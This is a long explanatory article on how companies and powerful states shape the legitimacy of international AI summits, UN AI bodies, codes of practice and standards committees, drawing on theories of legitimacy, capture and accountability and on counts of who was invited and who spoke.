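# Legitimacy and the influence of companies and states in AI summits and governance bodies

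## The forums and what legitimacy means

AI governance forums are international meetings, expert bodies and drafting groups in which governments, companies and others discuss the risks of artificial intelligence and write declarations, pledges or technical standards. The best known are the AI summit series, which the United Kingdom opened at Bletchley Park in November 2023, and two United Nations bodies that the General Assembly created in August 2025. None of them can pass a law, and their output has effect only if governments and companies act on it. Much of their influence therefore depends on their legitimacy, meaning their claim to make decisions that others should respect.

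In *The Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, Tallberg, Erman and colleagues (2023) gave two reasons why AI has become an international matter. The first is that a handful of corporations in the United States, China and Europe develop the technology and operate across many jurisdictions. The second is that its effects cross borders, and a state with looser rules can gain an edge over stricter neighbours. AI has no central body equivalent to the World Trade Organization in trade. It is governed by partly overlapping arrangements with no hierarchy among them, which political scientists call a regime complex. Using a Council of Europe inventory, Tallberg and colleagues counted 166 initiatives by international organisations between 2015 and 2021, against 154 by national authorities. Governments have since added considerably to the overlap.

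The table lists the forums that matter most for the influence of companies and powerful states. "Civil society" means organisations outside government and business, such as rights groups, trade unions and charities.

| Forum | Convener | Who may take part | Binding? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Park summit, November 2023 | United Kingdom | Invited governments, companies, researchers, civil society, international organisations | No |
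| Seoul summit, May 2024 | South Korea and the United Kingdom | The same groups, by invitation | No |
| Paris summit, February 2025 | France, with India as co-chair | The same groups, from over 100 countries | No |
| New Delhi summit, February 2026 | India | The same groups | No |
| Geneva summit, 21–22 June 2027 | Switzerland | The same groups | Aims at partnerships and joint initiatives |
| UN scientific panel | UN General Assembly | 40 experts in a personal capacity | No |
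| UN Global Dialogue | UN General Assembly | All UN member states and "relevant stakeholders" | No |
| EU code of practice for general-purpose AI | European Commission's AI Office | Independent experts as chairs; companies, researchers and civil society as contributors | Voluntary, with legal advantages for signatories |
| Standards committees | International and European standards organisations | National standards bodies and the experts they send | Voluntary, unless a law or contract refers to the standard |

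### The summits

The UK government chose the guests for the Bletchley summit. According to UKTN's *AI Safety Summit will be limited to ‘about 100 attendees’* (2023), the organisers wanted a small, focused meeting, split roughly between ministers, chief executives of leading AI companies, academics and civil society. The guest list in the UK government's *AI Safety Summit* (2023) included China and Kenya, the model developer OpenAI, the data-analysis contractor Palantir and the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against bias in AI.

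Only governments signed the resulting Bletchley Declaration, and ministers told the UK Parliament that 28 did so. It covered frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman, 2025) describes it as the first major international declaration on AI safety signed by both the United States and China. At Seoul six months later, companies also signed safety pledges of their own. These were voluntary commitments, public promises that no law obliges the signatory to keep.

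The Paris summit was larger and broader. The AI Action Summit's *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025) lists the private sector and civil society among the participants and covers only civil uses of AI. The Council of the European Union's *Endorsement of the Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial intelligence* (2025), from the week before, asked the member states to approve the statement as an "NBI", Brussels shorthand for a non-binding instrument.

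A year later in New Delhi, the short declaration of the AI Impact Summit (2026) used the word "voluntary" ten times, once in praise of "industry-led voluntary measures". Fortune (2026) reported that 88 countries and international organisations had adopted it, including the United States and China. An Indian government copy lists 89 endorsers and Vikaspedia's *New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact* gives 91, probably because endorsements kept arriving after the summit closed. All 89 endorsers on the government list are states or intergovernmental bodies.

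No treaty or permanent secretariat ties the summits together, so each host can pick the theme and the guests. Digital Watch's *Geneva 2027 Summit and Switzerland’s vision for AI* shows how the focus has changed: existential risk at Bletchley, innovation and security in Seoul, economic and social effects in Paris, and development and inclusion in New Delhi. Geneva's theme is "Bridging Innovation and Trust". The Swiss Federal Office of Communications' *Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026) also announces preparatory events open to governments, businesses, researchers and civil society. Swissinfo reported from New Delhi that the United Arab Emirates will host the summit after Geneva's, in 2028.

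### The UN bodies, codes and standards

The UN's members agreed in 2024 to set up a scientific panel and an annual dialogue on AI, both confined to non-military uses. The UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025) set out the details a year later. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 members, who serve three-year terms and write one report a year summarizing existing research. The Secretary-General recommends the members and the Assembly appoints them. Candidates must disclose conflicts of interest, and no more than two members may share a nationality or an affiliation. The Assembly barred UN employees from the panel but did not bar company employees. It also required the reports to be "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive," which means the panel may explain what the evidence implies for a decision but may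 not tell governments what to decide.

The Global Dialogue on AI Governance is an annual meeting of up to two days, open to governments and "all relevant stakeholders". Two Co-Chairs, one from a developing country and one from a developed country, write a summary at the end. EJIL: Talk!'s *Dialogue as Governance* (2026) calls it the first universal forum with a General Assembly mandate in which governments and others can deliberate on AI governance. Earlier international work came mostly from smaller groups of countries, such as the G7 rich democracies and the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD). The Dialogue first met in Geneva in July 2026 and will meet again in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027.

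Groups that draft codes and standards attract less attention than summits, though their texts often have more legal effect. The EU's AI Act places duties on providers of general-purpose models, and the European Commission's AI Office organized the drafting of a code of practice that explains how to meet them. Independent experts chaired the working groups and wrote the drafts, while companies, academics and civil society commented on successive versions. A company may decline to sign the code, but it must then show in another way that it complies with the Act.

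Technical standards work in a similar way. National standards bodies send experts, many of them company employees, to committees of the International Organization for Standardization and the International Electrotechnical Commission, and to their European counterparts CEN and CENELEC. Standards are voluntary, but once the European Commission lists a European standard in the EU's Official Journal, a company that follows it is legally presumed to meet the matching requirements of the law. World trade rules also call for governments to base technical regulations on international standards where suitable ones exist. Tallberg and colleagues class standards, declarations and codes as soft law, in contrast to the hard law of statutes and treaties. The EU examples show how soft law can gain legal effect once a statute refers to it.

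Diplomats classify all these processes as multilateral or multistakeholder. In a multilateral process, states are the members and make the decisions. In a multistakeholder process, governments, companies, civil society and researchers all take part. Most AI forums mix the two, which is clearest in who may speak and who may decide. Companies spoke at Bletchley, but only governments signed the declaration. The UN Dialogue has a multistakeholder plenary, but the Assembly told the Co-Chairs of the 2027 session to seek "common understandings" through consultations between governments, with contributions from everyone else "taken into account". Standards committees are unusual because their members are national bodies, some of them private associations, and a company engineer may write the clause that a national delegation later votes on.

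### Legitimacy as a right and as a belief

Critics who call a summit illegitimate may mean that it lacks either normative or perceived legitimacy. Normative legitimacy, which philosophers argue about, is a forum's right to make decisions that others should respect, judged by a stated moral standard. Perceived legitimacy, which survey researchers can measure, is the belief of the people or states affected that the forum has that right.

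Social media companies show how public trust and moral legitimacy can diverge. Abiri (2026), in *Regulating for AI Legitimacy*, credits the platforms with gains including far wider access to an audience, lower barriers to speaking and organising, and more user creativity. Over the same years, the public came to question why a few firms should decide what people could say and see, and the companies faced the prospect of users leaving and regulators intervening. Someone whose moral standard counted only benefits to users could have judged the platforms legitimate while those users were losing trust in them. Conversely, a well-staged summit might win wide trust with a declaration that benefited no one.

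Abiri, writing about firms and AI systems, argues that voluntary compliance depends on people recognising an authority as rightful. This matters even more for forums that cannot compel anyone. He ties that recognition to rules from institutions that a political community already treats as authoritative, reasons that ordinary people can follow, and a credible way to challenge decisions. But people can believe in an institution because they know little about it, so judging a forum also requires a moral standard. Political theorists have offered several.

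### Input, throughput and output

The German political scientist Fritz Scharpf drew the most widely used distinction, between input and output legitimacy, in work on democracy that he later applied to the European Union. Decisions have input legitimacy when they deserve respect because the people subject to them had a say, directly or through representatives. They have output legitimacy when they deserve respect because they solve problems that those people could not solve alone. Scharpf linked the two to Abraham Lincoln's phrases about government "by the people" and "for the people". He thought European institutions had to rely mainly on output legitimacy because they lacked a strong common public.

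AI forums sit at different points on this scale. A small, invitation-only summit has little input legitimacy with the countries and groups it leaves out, and its defenders point to speed and focus. In the Center on International Cooperation's *The UN Has Built a Universal Forum for AI Governance* (2026), Joris de Mooij argues that the UN Dialogue's inclusivity gives it legitimacy but also makes agreement on substance harder, with a constant pull towards the lowest common denominator. The process is young, and the 2027 session will be the first serious test of this prediction. The New Delhi text already offers some support for it, since nearly 90 parties endorsed the text but it contains no binding duties.

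Vivien Schmidt, an American scholar of the EU, argued in 2013 that Scharpf's pair left out the process between input and output. She called the quality of that process throughput legitimacy. It depends on whether the process is competent, transparent and open to consultation with interested groups, and on whether those in charge answer for their conduct. For an AI code, the relevant facts would include who wrote the first draft, who could see the revisions, and whether outside comments changed anything.

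Schmidt added that strong results can partly make up for weak participation, and wide participation for disappointing results. Good procedure cannot make up for weakness in either, she argued, but bad procedure, such as secrecy or favouritism, can discredit both. Abiri's discussion of Meta's Oversight Board, a court-like body that reviews the company's decisions about users' posts, fits her claim well. The board made content moderation less arbitrary but did not justify Meta's having that power in the first place.

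### A threshold for global institutions

Scharpf and Schmidt distinguish kinds of legitimacy but do not say how much of each is enough. The philosopher Allen Buchanan and the political scientist Robert Keohane proposed a threshold in *The Legitimacy of Global Governance Institutions* (2006). They argued that requiring full justice would condemn every existing institution. They considered the consent of states too weak a test, because many governments do not represent their citizens and weak states often have little choice but to agree. They also thought global democracy was not feasible.

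Their own standard begins with the continuing consent of democratic states and adds further conditions:

- The institution does not persist in violating the least controversial human rights.
- It delivers benefits that states could not otherwise obtain, compared with feasible alternatives.
- Its conduct does not depart grossly from its own stated goals and procedures.
- It gives outsiders enough usable information to check these things, and to contest the terms on which it answers for its conduct.

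Buchanan and Keohane had in mind bodies such as the World Trade Organization and the UN Security Council, which issue rules and penalize those who break them. An AI summit does neither, and a body that cannot punish anyone needs less justification. The condition about stated goals still applies to any forum that publishes promises. The comparison with alternatives applies too, because governments have limited time, and a ministerial meeting that achieves little can take the place of one that might achieve more.

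The human rights condition is less settled for AI than it looks. An EJIL: Talk! analysis of delegations' statements at the first UN Dialogue found no reference to human rights, dignity or freedom in the statement of the Group of 77 and China, the main bloc of developing countries. Japan's and Türkiye's statements did not mention human rights either, whereas the EU, Australia and Uruguay grounded their positions in human rights law. Leaving human rights out of a short speech is weak evidence of rejecting them, and all these governments had let the founding resolution, which lists respect for human rights among its topics, pass by consensus. Still, critics who judge the forums by human rights are using a standard that some participants do not put first.

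### Capture and accountability

Critics of company influence often speak of regulatory capture, in which public policy favours a regulated industry over the public interest. The economist George Stigler gave the idea its modern form in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971). He argued that industries generally acquire regulation and shape it for their own benefit, for instance to keep out competitors. A rule may be worth a lot to a few firms and cost each consumer almost nothing, so the firms organise and pay for political influence while consumers do not.

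Later scholars thought Stigler's theory made capture too easy to allege. *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2014), edited by Daniel Carpenter and David Moss, sets a stricter test. It defines capture as regulation being repeatedly or consistently directed away from the public interest and toward the industry's, through the industry's own intent and action. Anyone alleging capture must therefore show what the public interest required, in terms that evidence could refute, that policy moved away from it, and that the industry sought the shift and acted in ways that plausibly caused it. The book also distinguishes strong capture, where the public would be better off with no regulation at all, from weak capture, where regulation still does some good but less than it should.

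Under this test, a long list of company guests at a summit does not prove capture. Neither does changing a text at a company's request, since the company may have corrected a technical mistake. The test is especially hard to meet for AI, because experts disagree about what the public interest requires and nobody can observe how a summit would have ended without the companies. In a chapter of the same book, James Kwak described a form of influence that a test that requires intent can miss, which he called cultural capture. Regulators come to share an industry's outlook because they identify with its people, respect their status and move in the same circles, and this can happen without anyone planning it.

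Accountability is a narrower idea than legitimacy, and people often confuse it with openness. The Dutch scholar Mark Bovens defined it in 2007 as a relationship in which an actor must explain and justify its conduct to a body that can question it and pass judgement, and in which the actor may face consequences. His definition has three elements:

1. **Information.** The actor reports what it did.
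2. **Debate.** The body asks questions, and the actor has to answer them.
3. **Consequences.** The body's judgement can cost the actor something. Bovens allowed for informal costs such as bad publicity as well as formal penalties.

A company that publishes a safety report is being transparent, but it is not accountable unless someone can make it answer questions about the report. The UN panel is more accountable. It presents its annual report at the Dialogue, its Co-Chairs take part in discussions with the General Assembly up to twice a year, and the Assembly may revisit the terms of both bodies at a review in the session that opens in September 2027. The summits have no comparable body above them. A host government answers to its own parliament, if it has one with real powers, but nobody holds the guests to account for what they promised at the summit.

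### Why companies are hard to leave out and hard to let in

AI companies hold the most capable models and much of the knowledge about how those models behave. A forum that excluded them would be writing about systems that most of its members cannot inspect, and it could not obtain promises from the firms that would have to keep them. This argument from output legitimacy is strongest on technical matters, such as how to test a model before release. But strict rules would burden the same companies, and other participants often have no independent way to check what company staff tell them. A forum that relies on such accounts loses some of its independence even if every company representative is honest. It may also be seen as less legitimate, however good the advice is.

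Powerful states create a similar difficulty. The United States and China have legal authority over most of the leading developers, so a forum that excludes them reaches few of those companies, while one that includes them can agree only on what both will accept.

Nobody in these forums seriously proposes to exclude companies. The Co-Chairs of the first UN Dialogue concluded that "no single government, company or institution can govern AI alone", according to the summary carried by the UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*. The harder disagreement is over what companies should be allowed to do there. A company can answer questions as a witness, comment on a draft, write the draft or approve the final text. Companies' expertise is a good reason to hear them as witnesses but a much weaker reason to let them write the draft, because a forum can use what a company knows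 without letting it choose the wording.

Hosts have begun to write safeguards, mostly about money. In *Federal Council sets out strategic direction for the Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026), the Swiss Federal Council put the cost of the main event at about 6 million Swiss francs and promised that sponsors' contributions would not influence the summit's strategic direction, official agenda or political outcomes. That promise does not cover the evidence, staff and draft language that companies also bring.

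## How invitations and agendas decide who is heard

The host of an AI summit draws up the guest list, assigns speaking slots and rooms, picks the date and decides who meets the political leaders. Each of these choices can exclude a group, including one that an earlier choice let in. In 2023 the British hosts kept the guest list short. The Indian hosts admitted the public in 2026 but kept civil society out on the day the leaders spoke. Eight months later, at a summit outside the main series, the Irish government gave more than four-fifths of the speaking slots to business.

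### The guest list

The UK government's *AI Safety Summit introduction* promised places at Bletchley for a small number of participants "who have already done thinking in this area". The area was frontier AI, so the rule favoured the leading developers and the research groups that already studied their models. It gave no weight to how strongly AI affected a group, the usual basis for claiming input legitimacy. Matt Clifford, who helped to plan the summit, also cited the small venue as a reason for the short list, UKTN reported.

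The table shows the number of entries on the UK government's list of confirmed attendees for Bletchley and on its list for Seoul, *AI Seoul Summit* (2024).

| Category | Bletchley, 2023 | Seoul, 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Academia and civil society | 46 (38%) | 9 (18%) |
| Industry | 40 (33%) | 18 (36%) |
| Governments | 27 (23%), without the UK as host | 20 (40%), with both hosts |
| Multilateral organisations | 7 (6%) | 3 (6%) |
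| Total | 120 | 50 |

Academia and civil society formed the largest category on the official guest list for the Bletchley summit, although critics writing for PoliticsHome described the guests as overwhelmingly a narrow section of the AI industry. Universities or parts of universities made up 17 of the category's 46 entries. The critics also said that no human rights groups attended, which is closer to the truth. The list includes the African Commission on Human and Peoples' Rights, an African Union body, and a few groups that campaign on rights in technology, but no trade unions and no general human rights organisation such as Amnesty International.

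The categories are loose. The UK government put EleutherAI, a nonprofit research group, under "Industry and related organisations", and Cohere for AI, the research arm of a company, under academia and civil society. The Technology Innovation Institute, a research centre in Abu Dhabi, counted as academic at Bletchley and as industry at Seoul. Reclassifying a few organisations would not alter the main change between the two summits, the fall in academia and civil society from 46 organisations to nine. Most of the large developers returned for Seoul, but most of the universities and campaign groups did not. *Reflections on the Seoul AI Summit*, by the Institute for the Future of Work, a British research body, notes the same thing and adds that firms sent legal staff to Seoul instead of their chief executives.

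Executives of medium-sized listed technology companies also complained that the Bletchley invitations went only to firms with the largest models, according to Axios' *Global leaders commit to pre-deployment AI safety testing* (2023). This was an overstatement, because the list also included smaller firms such as the security company Trail of Bits. Still, a summit can include many companies but represent only a few of the interests that businesses have in AI. For example, a firm that buys models from a large developer may want quite different rules than the developer does.

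Twelve of the civil society participants at Bletchley, including the Ada Lovelace Institute and the AI Now Institute, made a similar point about civil society representation. In CDT's *Post-Summit Civil Society Communique* (2023), they wrote that the hosts had invited only a small subset of the groups working on AI, and they described their own views as "the perspectives of a limited few". Their criticism carries some weight because they had been invited themselves. They asked in particular for more voices from outside the Global North.

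The Indian government dropped the invitation-only model for New Delhi. Alanoca and Okolo reported in *What got lost in the global AI summit circuit?* (2026) that the summit recorded 600,000 participants, against somewhat over 1,000 in Paris and 100 at Bletchley. The UK government's *Chair’s Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* puts the Bletchley figure at about 150. The New Delhi total probably includes people who came only for the exhibition, so it doesn't show how many took part in discussions. Even so, no earlier host had admitted the general public.

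### Consultation before the event

A group that helps to prepare a summit may achieve more than one that speaks at it, and the French government opened the preparation of the Paris summit further than the British government had for its own. The French foreign ministry's *AI Action Summit* page announced a steering committee, and the organisers set up five working groups, on public service AI, the future of work, innovation and culture, trust, and global governance. The *Artificial Intelligence Action Summit Press Kit* said that the working groups included more than 700 stakeholders and that the organisers had also consulted 800 companies and civil society organisations. The figure of 800 does not show how many were companies.

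People who took part disagree about how much this achieved. In *AI Action Summit*, published by the Partnership on AI, the organization's member on the steering committee praised the regular consultations and open calls for ideas. The Partnership is a nonprofit that brings technology companies together with researchers and campaigners. Australia also had a seat on the committee, and *Australia signs Paris AI Action Summit statement*, from its Department of Industry, Science and Resources, credits the committee and working groups with having "led the summit outcomes". *Multistakeholder Promises and Power Gaps in Global AI Summits*, by Hickok, Mohan and colleagues (2026), is more critical, describing the impact of the Paris groups as "variable" and noting that access to the main summit was restricted. All of these writers have a stake in the answer, the first two as members of the committee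 and Hickok's group as advocates of wider participation. None of them traces a sentence of the final statement back to a working group, which is the kind of evidence that could settle the disagreement.

Working-group members were not guaranteed a place at the summit. On 5 February 2025, five days before it began, the French think tank Renaissance Numérique (2025) wrote that nobody yet knew which civil society organisations would take part, or how, although the organisers had promised a gathering "as inclusive as possible". Late notice is a bigger problem for a small charity in Nairobi than for a company with a Paris office, because the charity's staff need visas, cheap flights and time to agree on a position. The digital rights organisation Access Now attended, but wrote in *AI Action Summit* that it regretted that the hosts had invited so few others to the official event.

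The Indian organisers also ran working groups, and added "expert engagement groups" and a system for accrediting events that other organisations held before and during the summit. The Global Network Initiative, whose members include technology companies, academics and human rights groups, made particular use of these opportunities with the Centre for Communication Governance at National Law University Delhi. They held seven events before the summit, four of them with Indian government accreditation, and spent a year urging officials to include civil society. According to the Global Network Initiative's *Summary of AI Impact Summit Activities*, they contributed to two of the expert groups and helped shape the voluntary commitments on multilingual AI that companies announced in New Delhi.

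That is the most specific claim that civil society influenced the result of any of these summits. It comes from the organisation that takes the credit, and the commitments were voluntary industry pledges on a subject where companies and campaigners want much the same thing. Still, it shows that outside groups had at least one working way to influence an outcome of the Indian process.

### Speaking slots

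*India's 'AI Impact Summit' Promises Little More Than Spectacle* (Gupta, 2026), the best-known analysis of the New Delhi programme, appeared the day before the summit opened and covered all 793 public events. Apar Gupta is a lawyer and the founding director of the Internet Freedom Foundation, an Indian digital rights group. He found that central and state government bodies helped organise about 40% of the sessions, while multinational companies and industry associations accounted for another 35%. If the two groups do not overlap, that is roughly 317 and 278 sessions, which leaves about 198 for everyone else.

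Nearly 200 sessions is a lot compared with earlier summits, which had compact official programmes. Gupta's main objection was about prestige. Chief executives had a "CEO Roundtable" and shared a "Leaders' Plenary" with governments, but trade unionists, human rights defenders and marginalised communities had no platform of equal standing. He also ran what he called a rough keyword analysis and found that words such as "innovation" and "scale" were very common across the agenda, while "surveillance", "discrimination" and "caste" were mostly missing from the titles of high-level plenaries. Titles are weak evidence of what speakers say, though they are better evidence of what the organisers wanted to advertise.

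Ireland's International AI Summit, held in Dublin on 14 October 2026, was part of the country's six-month presidency of the Council of the European Union. The Government of Ireland's *International AI Summit* (2026) site promoted it as a way to harness AI for Europe's competitiveness and said that delegates could come by invitation only. About 1,500 people were due to attend, and the government did not publish their names. Five days beforehand, Carolan (2026), in *At Ireland’s AI Summit, Tech Industry Dominates as Civil Society Sits Out*, reported a count of the speakers on the official agenda:

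| Who held the slot | Slots |
|---|---|
| Executives of companies or business groups | 37 |
| European commissioners | 3 |
| The Taoiseach (prime minister) and three other Irish ministers | 4 |
| Trade union representative | 1 |
| Academics | 0 |
| Civil society organisations | 0 |
| Total | 45 |

Business therefore held 37 of the 45 slots, or 82% of the mix the audience would hear. Officials speak at almost any government conference, so leaving out their seven slots gives a better picture of whom the government picked from outside its ranks. Business held 37 of the remaining 38 slots, or 97%.

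The single exception was a representative of the Communications Workers' Union, who shared a ten-minute slot on the changing world of work with Technology Ireland, an employers' group. Unions had to push for even that. In July, Irish unions had complained that the programme had no place for workers, and the Financial Services Union called on the minister to invite unions to take a full part. Carolan also described a health care panel made up of three pharmaceutical companies and a firm that uses AI to discover peptides, with no patient or health authority.

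The Irish Human Rights and Equality Commission (IHREC) is a public body with a formal role in protecting fundamental rights under the EU's AI Act. In April, it asked the summit's organisers to include human rights experts as speakers and offered to propose names (IHREC, *Letter to the Department of Enterprise, Tourism and Employment*, 2026). Two months later, its director wrote again to say that the department had not answered and that the details published so far showed no discussion of fundamental rights (Malone, *Human rights and Equality Considerations in the International AI Summit 2026 Programme*, 2026).

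Carolan's dispatch from the summit, *Riverdance Inside, Protestors Outside at Ireland’s Big AI Branding Bash* (2026), broadly supports the count. Industry executives dominated the programme, as the agenda had suggested, and protesters outside objected to the lack of independent or critical voices. Carolan did not count the speakers again, so the 82% figure describes only the planned programme. She did learn that the organisers added the union's slot after Irish lawmakers challenged the minister at a committee hearing. The answer to a parliamentary question showed that the state had set aside €341,000 for the event from its presidency budget, but not what two other state agencies had paid.

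The Dublin programme has a reasonable defence, since a government that wants to promote the use of AI in business will naturally invite businesses. The executives also talked about more than growth. The Irish Times' *Tech leaders outline AI dangers and opportunities at Dublin summit* (2026) reported that a co-founder of Google DeepMind called recent incidents "early warning shots" of the technology's potential for harm.

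The defence is weaker because the day was more than a trade fair. The Irish government, which depends heavily on taxes from technology companies, used it to launch a "Dublin Declaration" on trusted, safe and sovereign AI for Europe. Ireland was also chairing the last stage of negotiations on the Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to EU digital law that covers data protection. Carolan watched a former European commissioner ask a panel of executives from companies including Siemens, Zalando and Ericsson what kind of regulation Europe should pursue. The question was fair, but the agenda had no panel where a consumer group or a data protection scholar could answer it.

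People invited to speak at a summit are not always free to choose what they say. The International Telecommunication Union (ITU), a UN agency, holds the yearly AI for Good summit in Geneva. Alanoca and Okolo wrote that almost half of the speakers in 2025 came from technology companies. They also wrote that Abeba Birhane, who founded the AI Accountability Lab and studies the harms of AI systems, faced censorship there on critical topics such as AI's effects on society.

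Both statements are weaker evidence than the Dublin count, which anyone can repeat from the agenda. Alanoca and Okolo did not give the total number of speakers, describe what Birhane had to change, or include the ITU's side. But if the charge is right, it is more serious than a lopsided programme. Organisers who invite a critic and then edit the talk get credit for openness, and the audience cannot know that it heard a shortened version.

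### Dates, rooms and costs

Open admission removed one barrier to attending the New Delhi summit, but others remained. The summit fell in the same week as the Lunar New Year and the start of Ramadan. Alanoca and Okolo reported that Alondra Nelson, a former director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, argued at the summit that these dates had kept important people away. They did not estimate how many. The people most likely to have missed it would have come from East Asia and Muslim-majority countries, which is awkward for the first summit in the series held in the Global Majority.

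Nelson made the point on a panel that was itself hard to attend. It was the summit's only all-women panel, and it was held in the last session of the last day, in a room far from the centre of events. The placement of one panel could have been accidental, but with hundreds of sessions to choose from, a host who accepts every proposal still decides which ones people are likely to find by assigning times and rooms.

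Money also affects who is heard. Gupta wrote that some hotel rooms in Delhi had reached $6,000 a night. The Global Network Initiative and its partner paid the travel costs of 52 civil society leaders, most of them from the Global Majority. They also held a convening on 17 February that the Indian government recognised as an official satellite event. More than 400 people came, from over 55 countries. The organisers' breakdown by type adds up to 360 people, of whom 144 (40%) came from civil society and 37 (10%) from industry. The event's sponsors included Google, Amazon and Airbnb, along with several foundations.

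Boston Global Forum's *Paris AI Action Summit* reproduces the rules for satellite events in Paris. Organisers could expect no help from the French government, "financial or otherwise", but they could use the summit's logo if they reported their results and agreed to promote the summit and its objectives. A group that disagreed with those objectives would have found the last condition hard to accept.

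The rules do not seem to have stopped people from speaking openly at the summit's fringe events. Linda Griffin of Mozilla, the nonprofit behind the Firefox browser, told Computer Weekly for its *AI Action Summit review* that she found "freer conversations" there, including open anger about how few companies control the market. She also said the French had made the summit more inclusive. *France's AI Action Summit*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, gives a less positive account of the arrangement. Industry and investors were busy showing their products and looking for deals, while the other participants "seemed to be having an entirely separate, although very lively, summit".

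Costs will matter again in 2027 because Geneva is one of the most expensive cities in the world. Many participants from poorer countries will also need visas. Hickok and colleagues expect fewer academics and civil society groups from the Global Majority to come unless somebody makes a deliberate effort to bring them.

### Access to leaders

The hosts at Bletchley scheduled the broad discussion for the first day and the leaders for the second. The UK government's programme for 1 November 2023 had eight roundtables with guests from different fields. The press could not attend, but Computer Weekly's *AI Safety Summit: Day one review* (2023) reported some of what happened. Alexandra van Huffelen, then the Dutch digital minister, said that company representatives had presented their safety policies and that many of the researchers, campaigners and officials present had told them these were not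 good enough. She also wanted trade unions and "ordinary people" at future summits. The companies evidently had to answer questions in a small mixed meeting, which rarely happens in a large hall with prepared speeches.

On the second day, Prime Minister Rishi Sunak met a much smaller group. The meeting produced a plan for governments and companies to work together on testing new models before and after release, set out in the UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023). The statement lists 11 governmental participants, including the European Union, and ten companies, with Google and Google DeepMind counted separately. It lists no civil society organisation and none of the African or Latin American governments on the guest list.

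The UK government's summary of the summit mentions civil society representatives at the leaders' meeting on the second day, and Axios identified Amba Kak of the AI Now Institute as one of three at the table. The names in the statement can also be explained innocently, because it set out what governments and developers would do about testing and gave campaigners nothing to carry out. Still, companies had the most seats relative to their critics at the meeting that produced the most concrete result.

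Giving companies access to summits can help governments hold them to account. Before the Seoul summit, the UK government's *UK and Republic of Korea to build on legacy of Bletchley Park* announced that selected industry leaders would join the heads of government online to explain how they were keeping the promises they had made at Bletchley. Such meetings let heads of government question chief executives, but someone present must know enough to challenge the answers, and that person is often an independent researcher.

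The guest list for the Paris summit's working dinner was broader. An Irish minister told the Irish parliament that political, business and civil society leaders all attended the dinner at the Élysée, the French president's residence (Oireachtas, 2025). The speakers at the next day's closing ceremony included the leaders of France, India and the European Commission, as well as JD Vance, the American vice-president. The panellists the minister named were Sundar Pichai of Google, the musician Pharrell Williams and the head of the International Telecommunication Union.

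The sharpest dispute is over who could attend the fourth day of the New Delhi summit, 19 February 2026, when Modi spoke before other heads of state and senior executives. Hickok and colleagues state that civil society was not permitted to attend. Alanoca and Okolo report that Nelson made the same complaint. Hickok and three colleagues work for the two organisations that ran the large satellite event, and their article also praised the Indian government for its working groups, its accredited sessions and its admission of the public. They had good reason to present the summit as a success, which makes their criticism more believable.

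Security is a plausible reason for a short guest list on a day with so many heads of state, but it would not explain why the organisers made room for executives but not for civil society. Both groups could have sent a few people whom the police had vetted.

### What the counts measure

The published figures for these summits use different units. The British lists count organisations, Gupta counted the organisers of sessions, Carolan counted speaking slots, and Alanoca and Okolo referred to speakers. Suppose an Indian ministry organises a panel of four company executives and one professor. Counting by organiser makes this a government session, even though 80% of its speakers are from business. If one of the executives also gives a keynote, that adds a speaking slot but not a speaker. A list of organisations has one entry for the professor's university and one for a company that sends five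 people.

For this reason, Gupta's 35% and Carolan's 82% do not show that business was more dominant in Dublin than in New Delhi, though it may well have been. The units also do not reflect how long or how prominently someone spoke. In Dublin, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, gave the morning keynote and the trade unionist had half of a ten-minute slot, but each counts as one speaker.

Influence is separate from all of these. Industry supplied a third of the organisations on the Bletchley list but ten of the 21 participants named in the testing statement. A company can win a change of wording in private without speaking publicly, while a campaigner can give a talk that no negotiator hears. Speaking may even backfire. After a day of company presentations at Bletchley, van Huffelen said that they "made me believe we need to regulate as fast as we can". To show influence, a researcher would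 have to compare successive drafts of a text with what each participant had asked for, or find officials willing to explain why they changed their minds.

Speaker counts are still good evidence of who had the opportunity to be heard. The split of 37 to one among the outside speakers in Dublin is too lopsided to be chance, and it shows something about what the Irish government wanted from the day. It does not prove regulatory capture, because it does not show that any policy changed.

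### The participation paradox

Hickok and colleagues use the phrase "participation paradox" for a pattern they see across the summit series. Hosts invite civil society groups to speak at more and more sessions, but the groups still have little part in setting the agenda or making decisions. New Delhi was the most open summit so far by number of panels, but it may have differed little from the others in who could alter the declaration.

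Much of this results from the order in which hosts plan a summit. A government usually chooses the theme early and negotiates the declaration with other governments through diplomatic channels. It invites proposals for sessions on a separate track, and the negotiators don't have to read what the sessions produce. Hickok and colleagues point out that the summits have no standard procedure for collecting contributions and passing them on, and that the late choice of hosts forces outside groups to react to each new agenda instead of preparing for it. They write that the terms of inclusion in New Delhi "weren't negotiated; they were granted". Hosts can also withdraw access, as the organisers did for the leaders' day.

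Governments can argue that civil society should be heard but that they should make the decisions themselves. Nobody elected the Ada Lovelace Institute or Access Now, and a citizen might reasonably prefer that ministers, who can lose their jobs at an election, settle the text of a declaration. Buchanan and Keohane's standard for global institutions also starts from the consent of democratic states and gives outside groups the role of checking and contesting those institutions.

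But the argument applies equally to companies. Google is also unelected, yet its chief executive has shared a stage with heads of government. A host who applied the argument consistently would either keep both companies and campaigners out of the leaders' meetings or admit both on the same terms. The argument also holds only if civil society can be heard in time to affect what governments decide, and a session on the last day of a summit is too late. The Swiss government has opened its preparatory events for Geneva to civil society, but it has already chosen the theme.

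## How companies influence ideas and evidence

Before a government chooses a summit's theme, companies have already helped shape its view of what AI can do and which AI risks matter most. They brief ministers, publish their own safety policies, fund research and decide how much outsiders can learn about their models. Most of this is legal and some of it is useful, so this influence is harder to judge than an unbalanced list of speakers.

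### Six channels

For *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (2024), Wei, Ezell and colleagues asked experts how industry influences American policy on general-purpose AI. They held 17 anonymous interviews of 40 to 60 minutes in January and February 2024, including one with a group. Two were with current or former congressional staff, five with researchers, six with American think tanks, advocacy groups and a foundation, and four with European and British organisations. The interviewer showed participants a table of possible channels of influence and asked first what was missing, then which channels mattered most in AI policy. Two colleagues coded the transcripts independently.

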